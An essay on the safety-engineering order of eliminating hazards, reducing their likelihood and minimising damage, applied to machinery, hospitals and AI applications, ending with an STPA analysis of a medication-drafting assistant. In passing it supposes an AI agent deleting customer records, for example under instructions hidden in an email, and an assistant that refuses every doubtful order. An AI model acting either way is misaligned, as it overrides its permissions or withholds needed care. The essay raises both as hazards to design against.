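# Eliminating hazards, reducing their likelihood and minimising damage: an ordered design strategy for safety-critical systems and AI applications

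## The three stages and the terms they use

System safety engineers look for dangerous conditions in a design and deal with them before an accident happens. Their central rule sets the order of work. They first try to remove the dangerous condition altogether. If they cannot, they make it less likely. Because it could still arise, they also prepare to keep the damage as small as possible. Engineers follow this rule for aircraft, factory machines and chemical plants, and some researchers now apply it to products that contain artificial intelligence.

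An old-fashioned refrigerator shows how the stages differ. Its door closed with a mechanical latch that opened only from the outside, so a child who climbed in and pulled the door shut could suffocate. Elimination replaces the latch with a magnetic strip, so that a child can push the door open from inside. Reduction keeps the latch but makes a child less likely to get shut in, for instance by adding a key lock. Damage minimisation applies once a child is trapped, and might consist of air holes and an alarm that sounds when something moves behind the closed door. The magnetic door works whether or not anyone is paying attention, whereas the lock helps only if adults use it and the alarm only if somebody hears it.

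In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells designers to try to eliminate a hazard first. If that "is not possible or requires unacceptable tradeoffs", they should reduce its likelihood, reduce its consequences should it occur, and draw up contingency plans to limit the damage.

Leveson's main example illustrates both parts of that proviso. An experimental robot meant to service the heat tiles on the belly of the Space Shuttle could tip over when it extended its arm. A long and wide base would prevent tipping, but the robot had to enter through doors 1.1 metres wide, so a wide enough base was impossible. A very heavy base would also prevent tipping and was feasible, but a heavy robot does more harm when it bumps into someone, and workers cannot easily push it aside in an emergency. She sets the heavy base aside,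 but the designers should return to it if the later stages yield something worse.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. In system safety, losses have always included more than death and injury. For a probe to an icy moon, Leveson's list of losses includes contaminating the moon with organisms from Earth and failing to collect the scientific data. International standards use the word "harm", but their definitions vary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for designing machines, covers only injury and damage to health.

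The wide definition suits AI applications better, because many of them have no physical contact with people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk classification system and the state wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes, losses that the machinery standard's definition would leave out.

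Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. She writes this as hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident. At a chemical plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals, while the wind and the number of people living downwind are environmental conditions. Under this split, the hazard covers what the plant's designers can influence.

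The definition does not mention failure, and an accident at a chemical reactor in England shows why. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes a computer that controlled both the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve. Every component had worked as specified. The hazard was the combination of catalyst in the reactor and too little cooling. Leveson writes that if the engineers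 had foreseen it, they would simply have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve.

ISO/IEC define a hazard differently, as a "potential source of harm". The ISO draft adds that this source may be present throughout normal use, like a machine's moving parts or a welding arc. Leveson rejects such definitions because almost every state of a system has the potential to do harm. An aircraft in flight would count as a hazard, which the designer of an air traffic control system could eliminate only by keeping all aircraft on the ground. She instead defines the hazard as two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation, a state that air traffic never needs to be in. The standards call people's exposure to a hazard a "hazardous situation", which partly overlaps with Leveson's definition of a hazard, but eliminating a hazard still means different things under the two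 definitions.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver died. Dobbe cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path and that its design allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods.

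On Leveson's definition, the hazard here is a state of the whole system in which a car under automatic control is heading into crossing traffic that it cannot detect, with nobody watching the road. Designers can remove that state. Dobbe proposes either making crossing trucks detectable or confining the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create hazardous conditions. Software that engages only on roads without crossings would do the second, with the same model and the same error rate. It would do nothing about a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead, and it would need a dependable way to identify roads without crossings. If a hazard is instead defined as a source of harm, designers might name the moving car, which they cannot eliminate and still have a car. An engineer who starts from the AI might name the vision model's mistakes, which training makes rarer without guaranteeing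 that none remain. In either case, designers would move to the second stage and work on a better model or louder warnings.

Even within a single vocabulary, the wording of a hazard affects how a safety measure is classified. *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of lecture slides (Leveson, 2006), classes the magnetic refrigerator latch as hazard reduction. If the hazard is "a child inside a closed refrigerator", the magnet does not prevent it and only lets the child out. But the magnet does eliminate the hazard if it is defined as "a child behind a door that will not open from inside". Anyone who claims to have eliminated a hazard should therefore have written the hazard down first. Peter Ladkin, who studies the logic of safety concepts, credits Leveson with the most careful reading of engineering usage, but argues from a simple example that her definitions of hazard and risk fail and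 that the alternatives do no better.

### Why the hazard belongs to the system

Dobbe extends Leveson's definition to AI in general, arguing that hazards belong to the system in which people use a model, and that the model is only one part of that system. He starts from her lesson that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and objects that AI safety research has concentrated on the model's objective, data and parameters.

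Dobbe's example is predictive policing, the use of models to forecast crime. Developers can adjust such a model until its outputs satisfy a chosen measure of fairness. But when a police force with biased habits uses it, officers use their discretion in ways that lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already patrolled too heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. Because the whole loop produces the discrimination, correcting the model alone will not remove it. Dobbe would draw the system boundary wide enough to include the places the data comes from and the practices of the officers who use the forecasts.

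Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide to the terms of the medical-device risk standard, also notes that incorrect information from medical software cannot harm anyone directly. It is a link in a chain of causes that may end in a hazard. If a model misreads a scan, the misreading is an error, and the resulting hazard might be that a patient is about to receive a treatment that will injure them. A doctor, a second test or a pharmacist may come between the two, and a designer can intervene at each of these points.

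The wide boundary has a drawback, because it includes things that the model's developer does not control. Leveson holds designers responsible only for the factors they can control, including requirements passed down from the designers of the larger system. Dobbe accepts this and assigns responsibility for the other factors to institutions such as operators and regulators. On this view, a model's error rate still matters as a cause of hazards, and it is often the cause the developer is best placed to change.

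### Risk, controls, safe states and residual risk

Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. That is the ISO/IEC definition, and Leveson breaks it down further, into four quantities:

- the severity of the worst damage the hazard could cause;
- the likelihood that the hazard occurs;
- the length of time for which it lasts, or people's exposure to it;
- the likelihood that the hazard, once present, leads to an accident.

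Elimination brings the likelihood of the hazard to zero, so the length of exposure, the chance that the hazard leads to an accident and the size of the loss no longer matter. Reduction lowers the likelihood of the hazard but leaves it above zero. Damage minimisation assumes the hazard is present and shortens the exposure, keeps the hazard from leading to an accident, or makes the loss smaller.

A control is any design feature, device or procedure that keeps the system out of a hazardous state. Examples are the key lock on the refrigerator and the rule about the order of the reactor's valves. Dobbe also counts regulation and organisational culture as controls, such as a workplace where people readily report problems.

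A safe state is a condition that the system can enter and hold without causing a loss. Which conditions qualify depends on the situation. Leveson notes that a nuclear power plant can rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, but an aircraft in flight often cannot. Some systems have a fallback short of shutdown. For example, faulty traffic lights can change to flashing red or yellow. Switching off an AI component leads to a safe state only if the rest of the system can work without it at that moment.

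Residual risk is the risk that remains after all these measures, and somebody has to accept it. The ISO draft distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer has finished from the smaller risk that remains after the user has also taken precautions. ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, down to a level of risk that society currently accepts. They warn that the public often takes it to mean protected from every hazard.

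### Versions of the order

Several professions have written down an order of this kind. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has five steps, the machinery standard has three, and the "hierarchy of controls" that workplace safety officers use usually has five levels. Some of these lists carry legal weight and others are advice. The table sorts their steps into the three stages and numbers each step by its place in its original list.

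| Version | Elimination | Reduction | Damage minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson, four steps | 1 Eliminate the hazard | 2 Make its causes less likely | 3 Control the hazard once it occurs; 4 reduce damage |
| Department of Defense, five steps | 1 Select a design without the hazard | 2 Alter the design; 3 add engineered features or devices; 5 signs, procedures, training | 4 Warning devices; 5 protective equipment |
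| ISO machinery draft, three steps | 1 Inherently safe design that removes a hazard | 1 Inherently safe design that lowers a risk; 2 guards and protective devices; 3 information for use | 2 Emergency stops and similar additions |
| Workplace hierarchy of controls, five levels | 1 Elimination; 2 substitution of something harmless | 2 Substitution of something less dangerous; 3 engineering controls; 4 administrative controls | 5 Personal protective equipment |

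Leveson's stages match the other lists only roughly, because Leveson sorts measures by whether they act before or after the hazard, while the other lists mostly sort them by type. A warning device, for example, can act before the hazard, like a low-fuel light, or after it, like a smoke alarm. Both ISO/IEC and the machinery draft use "inherently safe design" for design changes that remove a hazard and also for changes that only lower its risk, so a manufacturer can truthfully report having taken the first step without having eliminated any hazard.

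Leveson's third step, controlling a hazard that has already occurred, belongs with damage minimisation because both start once the hazard is present and both depend on a response prepared in advance. It could arguably be a separate stage, since a protection system that shuts down a plant in time may prevent the loss completely, which an escape route or a collapsible steering column cannot do.

### Where the order came from

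The order grew out of American military engineering after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. According to Leveson, investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many flight engineers argued that safety had to be designed in, as performance was. Ballistic missiles strengthened their case because missile accidents could not be blamed on pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. The usual practice of flying, investigating crashes and fixing their causes was too costly for such weapons, and unacceptable for those carrying nuclear warheads.

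The Air Force published the first system safety specification in 1962, and the first edition of MIL-STD-882 followed in 1969. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) required programmes to "eliminate or control" hazards. A later revision, *MIL-STD-882C*, ranked four kinds of measure: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures with training. The 2012 edition expanded the list to five, with elimination as a separate first step.

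Leveson brought this tradition to software. Her first book, *Safeware* (1995), surveyed what system safety engineers knew and practised. *Engineering a Safer World* explained accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour, whereas older methods had looked for chains of broken parts. Dobbe applied those lessons to AI in 2022. The ISO draft of October 2025 extends the machinery standard's scope to the main safety implications of machine learning, and adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to what designers must consider when identifying hazards.

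## Why elimination comes first and when to depart from the order

Every version of the order begins with elimination, and the simplest reason is that a hazard that cannot arise needs no working safeguard. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates this with ways to avoid injury while cutting grass. A string trimmer has no blade. The deck of an ordinary mower is a passive control because it keeps hands and feet away from the blade simply by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is an active control because it has to detect a condition and respond to it. Steel-toed shoes protect only operators who own a pair and wear them every time. Hendershot writes that the reliability of such measures "usually (but not always)" decreases in this order.

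Eliminating a hazard removes the need for safeguards against it, and so the need to check that those safeguards fail independently. Suppose a machine enters a dangerous state ten times a year, and an automatic cut-off fails on one in a hundred of those occasions. People then face the danger unprotected 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times a year. Adding a second cut-off that fails as rarely, and for unrelated reasons, reduces this to 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. But if both cut-offs need the same power supply, and it is down one in every thousand times the machine enters the dangerous state, the true figure is about 0.011, eleven times what the designer calculated. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

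### Causes that nobody foresaw

Such calculations need figures, and designers often have no reliable ones. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they do not know the probabilities and may not even know what the outcomes are. Hansson places much of engineering under uncertainty, including how people will behave with a new product and the unexpected failures of complex new software. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature, sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards, and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain them.

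Hansson's examples are extra strength and extra barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The waste would not need all these barriers by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, but they make sense because a canister might fail for a reason that nobody included in the analysis.

The same reasoning applies to elimination, as an AI application shows. Suppose a company uses a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other programs, to answer questions about customers' orders. The designers want to prevent the order records from being destroyed. If the agent's account has permission to delete records, they have to think of everything that might lead it to do so, such as an ambiguous request, a misread table, or instructions hidden in an email. They cannot know that their list is complete,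 and they could hardly estimate the probability of each item. If the database gives the account read-only permission, they do not need the list. Instructing the agent never to delete anything would not eliminate the hazard, because the agent might fail to follow the instruction.

Eliminating a hazard protects against causes the designers did not foresee, but it does not protect against hazards they have not identified. The agent with read-only access, for example, could still send one customer's address to another. Measures from the later stages sometimes cover more because they protect against harm from many sources, as lifeboats do whatever the cause of a sinking.

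Hansson uses lifeboats to argue against dropping the later stages when the earlier ones seem to have succeeded. The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Its builders considered it unsinkable and fitted lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson then imagines a ship judged unsinkable on the basis of a convincing analysis, which implies that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. He would fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

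Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of the ship sinking on any voyage. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of sinking is one in a thousand per voyage. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This is a good reason to keep some damage minimisation wherever a claim of elimination rests on a calculation or on software. The reason is much weaker for the string trimmer, because anybody can see that it has no blade.

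### Added parts, early choices and the burden on users

Safeguards can also cause injuries. Hendershot reports that after airbags came into wide use, they sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Hansson notes that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Elimination avoids these problems when it leaves the system with fewer parts. But it can also create new hazards, so designers have to examine the changed design as carefully as they would an added device.

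The usual cost argument is that changing an early design is cheaper than adding to it later. Hendershot describes a company that shipped ethylene oxide, a flammable and toxic gas, to its plant and stored it in a large tank. The company removed the need for both transport and storage by building a new plant next to the ethylene oxide plant and running a pipeline between them. A company can choose a plant's site only before construction. Owners can add alarms and sprinklers to an existing plant, but to move it they would have to build another. Other basic choices, such as the materials in a product or the tasks that a company gives to an AI component, also come early, whereas a designer can add a warning label at the end.

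This is a good reason to look for ways to eliminate a hazard first, but a weaker reason to choose elimination, because guards are also cheaper when designers plan for them from the start. The saving also varies. A software company can sometimes withdraw a permission within minutes of discovering a problem, but withdrawing a feature that customers have built their work around may be very expensive.

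Elimination also gives the work to designers rather than users. Hansson observes that designers can often solve safety problems that users would find virtually impossible to solve. A family cannot redesign its refrigerator's latch, so every owner would have to keep using the lock, and a child who climbs in has no say in whether they do. Likewise, a pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car has never read its manual and has no say in whether its instructions are followed.

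The designer's responsibility has limits, because nobody can predict every use of a product. Hansson gives the example of bridges, where people climb the arches, dive from them and throw things at the ships below. Most engineers have not traditionally regarded these as the designer's problems. Where misuse is hard to foresee, the people who operate the system will have to share the work of keeping it safe.

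### Evidence from workplaces

These arguments all rest on reasoning. The broadest test against accident data is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It includes 100 studies, found in searches up to July 2015, of 120 attempts to make workplaces safer. Sixteen of the studies were randomised controlled trials, 30 compared workplaces before and after a change with others that had not made it, and 54 followed injuries or similar measures over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

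Dyreborg and colleagues combined the results of studies that were similar enough as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of injury with a measure in place to the odds without it, so 0.28 means the odds were 72% lower. If the interval in brackets includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. The table shows some of their results.

| Type of measure | Follow-up | Study design | Odds ratio for injury (95% interval) |
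|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months | Randomised | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months | Before and after, with comparison group | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Teaching to raise awareness | Up to 12 months | Before and after, with comparison group | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Physical training of workers | Up to 12 months | Before and after, with comparison group | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
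| Counselling | 12 to 36 months | Randomised | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) |
| Enforcement of safety law | 12 to 36 months | Randomised | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Enforcement of safety law | 12 to 36 months | Before and after, with comparison group | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |

Engineering controls did better than most of the other measures, and the reviewers call the evidence for this strong. However, the randomised result for the first year is compatible with no effect, and the lower figure beneath it comes from studies that differed considerably. Studies that tracked injuries over time suggest that engineering controls have a moderate effect after one to three years and only a small effect after that. Counselling, which works entirely by changing people's attitudes, did surprisingly well, although the reviewers consider the evidence for it limited.

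Dyreborg and colleagues count elimination, substitution and physical barriers all as engineering controls, so their figures do not show whether removing a hazard works better than guarding against it. Within that category, they noticed that effects were largest when the change worked without any "decision-to-use" by workers, or when it designed the risk out. Hospital equipment that prevents needlestick injuries was a particularly strong example. Effects were smaller when workers could choose whether to use the new device.

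This is good support for placing measures that depend on people's choices late in the order. It offers less support for preferring elimination to a good passive guard, since a guard can also work without anyone deciding to use it. That preference still rests mainly on the arguments about working safeguards and unforeseen causes.

One study in the review did compare an engineering change with training. Lipscomb and colleagues followed construction workers who used pneumatic nail guns as a safer trigger and training in using the tool both became more common. Over four years, injuries per hour of tool use fell by 43%, although the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each year, the trigger accounted for more of the prevented injuries than the training did.

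Another study shows how well a low-ranking measure can work. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still ignored the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and remained low ten years later. Protective equipment is at the bottom of the workplace hierarchy, yet few of the engineering changes in the review achieved as much. The study only tracked injury rates at one workplace over time, so other changes may have contributed. The company also had power over its workers that a consumer product maker does not have over its customers.

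The evidence comes from physical injuries at work, and the reviewers could not check whether studies of unsuccessful measures had gone unpublished. They also warn against dismissing training, which they think does little alone but still has a role alongside other measures.

### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospital studies grade safety measures by their place in a hierarchy. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after searching for hazards in their own work. Two of the researchers independently sorted the measures into the five levels of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health's hierarchy, and agreed on 86% of them before discussing the rest. They classed 35 as administrative, six as engineering controls, one (a new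 standard pump for preventing blood clots) as substitution, and none as elimination. An earlier review they cite found that 3.3% of the measures hospitals proposed after incidents were eliminations and 78% were administrative.

Other hospitals show a similar pattern. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, which covers reports from 2017 to 2021 at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland, classifies between 23% and 54% of measures as weak, depending on the stage of the report. Almost half of the managers' entries proposed no action. *Our first review*, an evaluation of incident investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic. The investigators traced the error partly to unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended telling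 staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

These studies show only which measures hospitals choose, not whether those measures work. The researchers call a measure weak because of its type, before anyone has checked whether patients became safer. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, for instance, applies a scheme that grades engineering controls as strong and training as weak because training depends on changing what people do.

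Few studies cover what happened afterwards. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of investigations by hospitals, includes eleven articles, none of which has comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. In one, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better. Managers have an interest in thinking well of their own hospital's actions, so their ratings are poor evidence that the actions worked, though an action's label in the hierarchy is not evidence that it failed.

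### Objections to a fixed ranking

Liberati and colleagues conclude that a simple ranking of safety measures adds little in hospitals and may mislead the people who use it. They argue that the levels hide differences in quality. A slide presentation and a realistic group simulation are both training, but they may have very different effects. A measure also has to fit the cause of the problem, they argue. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may achieve more than new equipment. The ranking also does not account for whether senior managers back a measure and respected clinicians accept it, which partly determines whether it succeeds. They prefer schemes that sort measures without ranking them, such as Vincent and Amalberti's five safety strategies, from which a hospital picks whatever suits its conditions.

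These are good objections to ranking the many ways of making a hazard less likely, or to rejecting a training programme just because it is training. They are weaker objections to the rule that elimination comes first, because if a hazard cannot arise, the quality of the training against it no longer matters. In hospitals, however, designers can rarely eliminate a hazard. Two of the four teams were trying to recognise and treat sepsis and blood clots more quickly, and no redesign of a ward will stop patients from developing sepsis. Such a team would do better to ask how each remaining measure acts on the cause, and what evidence there is that it works, than to rank the measures by type. The study did not test the effects of the 42 measures, so it cannot establish how much harm the ranking does in hospitals.

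The hierarchy is still in official use. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, 483 patient safety specialists in England have completed a national course that encouraged them to use it to rank actions by preference.

Injury research raises a different difficulty. William Haddon, a physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, treated injury as damage done by energy, much as an infection is damage done by a microbe. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, refers to ten basic strategies for controlling this damage and calls one of them, raising the body's resistance, "a sometimes useful choice". This wording presents the strategies as options to choose from according to the injury people want to prevent.

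Haddon's account of car crashes shows why the last stage, damage minimisation, may offer the largest gain. Most early researchers looked for faults in the people who had caused the accidents. Hugh De Haven, who began publishing on the subject in 1942, studied how much force a body can survive. According to Haddon, De Haven's work showed that a substantial majority of the people killed in vehicle crashes would have survived the same crashes if their vehicles had protected them properly.

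Nobody can eliminate a moving car's energy, so even designers who follow the order have to go on to the later stages. But the example still counts against following the order slowly and literally. If a manufacturer spent ten years trying to prevent crashes before looking at the inside of the car, many people would die whom it could have saved. Designers should therefore work out the options at all three stages before committing to any, and use the order to choose between them. De Haven's case also shows that a last-stage measure need not depend on anyone's vigilance, since a padded dashboard protects a careless driver as well as a careful one.

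### When a later measure may come first

Leveson's proviso, that elimination may be impossible or may require unacceptable trade-offs, covers most of the reasons for departing from the order. Sometimes the hazard cannot be separated from the benefit. After airbags injured people, car owners could have them disarmed. This eliminated that hazard but left the owners less protected in a serious crash, which would be a bad trade-off for most adults.

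Urgency is another reason to depart from the order. Parents were initially advised that, because of airbags, children should always ride in the back seat. Hendershot regards procedures like this as the least reliable type of measure, but parents could follow it the same day. Later cars had airbags that inflated with less energy. The makers of an AI application may face the same situation when they discover a hazard after release. Telling users at once is sensible, even if a warning is the weakest measure available, provided that the company keeps working on the redesign. It should not stop because a quiet period follows the warning. Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that when no losses occur, people tend to believe that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

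A designer may also prefer a measure later in the order if it works nearly as well and costs far less. The Norwegian rule on eye protection provides the sort of evidence that would justify this choice, because it had a large effect that lasted for years in the place where the company would use the measure. An estimate made before anyone has tried the safeguard is much weaker evidence.

### Ranking measures and spending a budget

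The order ranks measures against a single hazard. Similarly, Hendershot writes that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. The order doesn't determine how to divide money between hazards, and people who use it for that can end up with more losses.

Suppose a company has three hazards to deal with, and the losses they cause are equally severe. All the figures are invented.

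| Hazard | Losses a year now | Possible measure | Cost | Losses avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | Eliminate | $1 million | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | Cut by 90% | $1 million | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | Eliminate | $4 million | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | Cut by 80% | $1 million | 0.4 |

Spending $1 million to eliminate A would avoid one loss in a hundred years, while spending it to cut B by 90% would avoid ninety. The company should spend the money on B, even though the measure against A ranks higher.

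With $4 million, the company could eliminate B and avoid one loss a year. If it cut both B and C instead, it would avoid 1.3 losses a year and have $2 million left. With this budget, the company therefore has a reason to stop at the second stage for B. Following the order is still useful because the company has to look for a way to eliminate B and find out the price. If elimination also cost $1 million, the company should choose it over the 90% cut.

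The same distinction explains why Dyreborg and colleagues think that law enforcement deserves support despite its small effect. If every workplace has one injury a year, an engineering change that prevents 70% of injuries in 100 workplaces prevents 70 injuries a year, while inspections that prevent 5% in 10,000 workplaces prevent 500.

These sums are only as good as the estimates in them, and an average can hide the fact that a few people bear most of the losses. The estimates can be tested by working out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. To justify spending the first $1 million on A, it would have to cause 0.9 losses a year, ninety times the company's estimate. An error that large is unlikely for a familiar machine with decades of accident records, but much more plausible for a new AI component in an untried use. Elimination is then worth more than the table shows,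 because it brings the losses from A to zero whichever estimate is right, while the 90% cut to B is a guess until the safeguard has been in use for some time.

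## Stating losses and hazards before choosing a design

The order ranks ways of dealing with a hazard, so designers have to identify the hazard before they can apply the order. They also have to do this early. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, cite a 1984 claim that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development.

The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from the losses and works back to the behaviour that could cause them. It can therefore cover accidents like the one at the English chemical reactor, in which every component worked as specified. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that older methods' assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

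In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts write down the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints, which are rules on the system's behaviour derived from the hazards. In the other three, they look for ways the system could break those rules. For example, a hospital might want an assistant, built on a general-purpose language model, that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders. A doctor would check and sign each draft, a pharmacist would release the drug, and a nurse would give it to the patient.

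### From losses to safety constraints

Analysts first ask who has a stake in the system and what each stakeholder values, then restate each value as a loss. Patients value their health and privacy, so a hospital's losses include a patient's death or injury and the disclosure of a patient's record. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts or causes at this point. Stating the loss as "a patient is injured because the model misread the record" would confine the rest of the analysis to the model.

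Next, the analysts draw the system boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. The hospital can decide which drugs the assistant may order, what data it receives, what the doctor sees before signing and what the pharmacy checks. A patient's physical reaction to a drug is outside the hospital's control, so it belongs to the environment. A hospital that buys the model from another company cannot retrain it, but can still choose a different model or give this one a smaller task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, share Dobbe's concern about boundaries that are too narrow. Here, a narrow boundary would include the assistant and the doctor, but not the pharmacist, the nurse or the staff who enter the data.

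The analysts can then name the hazards. Under Leveson's definition, "a patient receives a drug" is not a hazard, because a hospital has to give drugs. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which does not specify the dangerous condition. "Wrong" is also too vague, so the hospital has to define a wrong dose, for instance as one outside the range its pharmacists consider right for that patient.

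The analysts derive a safety constraint from the hazard by stating what must be true to prevent it. Under the handbook's method, they also write a second kind of constraint, which states what must happen if the hazard arises anyway.

| Hazard | Loss | Constraint to prevent the hazard | Constraint if the hazard arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose reaches the patient | Death or injury | Every dose that reaches a patient must be within that patient's range | Staff must discover the error in time to treat the patient |
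| A patient goes without a drug they need | Death or injury | Needed drugs must reach the patient within a set time | Staff must notice the gap and decide whether to give the drug late |
| Someone outside the treating team can read the record | Disclosure of the record | Only the treating team may have access | The hospital must cut off the access and tell the patient |

The third column calls for elimination or reduction, and the fourth for damage minimisation. None of the constraints names a device, because designers who settle on a solution this early may overlook a better one. Meeting one constraint can also make another harder to meet. For example, an assistant that refused every doubtful order would let fewer wrong doses through, but more patients would go without drugs they need.

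### Wrong answers and wrong doses

Suppose the team had written "the model gives a wrong answer" as its hazard. Leveson and Thomas call this confusing a hazard with its cause, and give "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as examples. Restated as a requirement, the hazard becomes "the model must not give a wrong answer", which leaves the team only accuracy to improve, as with the vision model in the Tesla crash. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify how a learned component should behave, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input.

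This wording also misses cases where the model makes no mistake. Suppose a nurse weighs a 20-kilogram child in pounds and types 44 into a field that the assistant reads as kilograms. The correct dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram. The model multiplies correctly but drafts an order for 440 milligrams instead of 200. The patient's list of current medicines may also be wrong before the model reads it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs.

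If the hazard is "a wrong dose reaches the patient", the designers can look for changes anywhere between the scales and the bedside. They could connect the scales to the record, so that nobody types in a weight. They could let the model propose the drug and have ordinary software calculate the dose from the pharmacy's table, but in this child's case the software would use the same wrong weight. A more accurate model would also have drafted the same order, and a pharmacy limit based on weight would have allowed it, since 440 milligrams is correct for a child of 44 kilograms. A limit based on age might catch the error. If none of these worked, nurses who watched the child closely after the first dose might notice the overdose in time.

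*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) separates hazards from model errors using a method based on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, experts go through a design with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to imagine how it might depart from its intended behaviour. The paper analyses an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. It names "erratic trajectory" as a hazard and lists misclassified images and missing camera data as possible causes. The proposed measures include a second, sound-based guidance system and a rule that the vehicle keep a safe distance when uncertain, neither of which requires a better image model.

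### Working back to the causes

In the second step of STPA, analysts draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and the instructions it gives are called control actions. Each controller acts on its process model, which is the information it has about the situation. The assistant's process model includes the child's recorded weight, and the doctor's includes whatever the doctor knows about the child.

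The diagram may already expose a flaw. If the signing screen shows the dose but not the weight used to calculate it, the doctor is responsible for catching errors but lacks the information to do so. The diagram also has to reflect how people really use the system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that an AI assistant's place in the hierarchy can change. Doctors control the assistant if they are free to ignore its drafts, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow those drafts.

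In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. The table applies them to the assistant's drafts.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The assistant drafts no order for a drug that the patient needs |
| The controller provides it | The assistant drafts an adult dose for a child |
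| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant drafts an order before the kidney results that determine the dose have arrived |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant drafts a repeat order that continues after the treatment should have ended |

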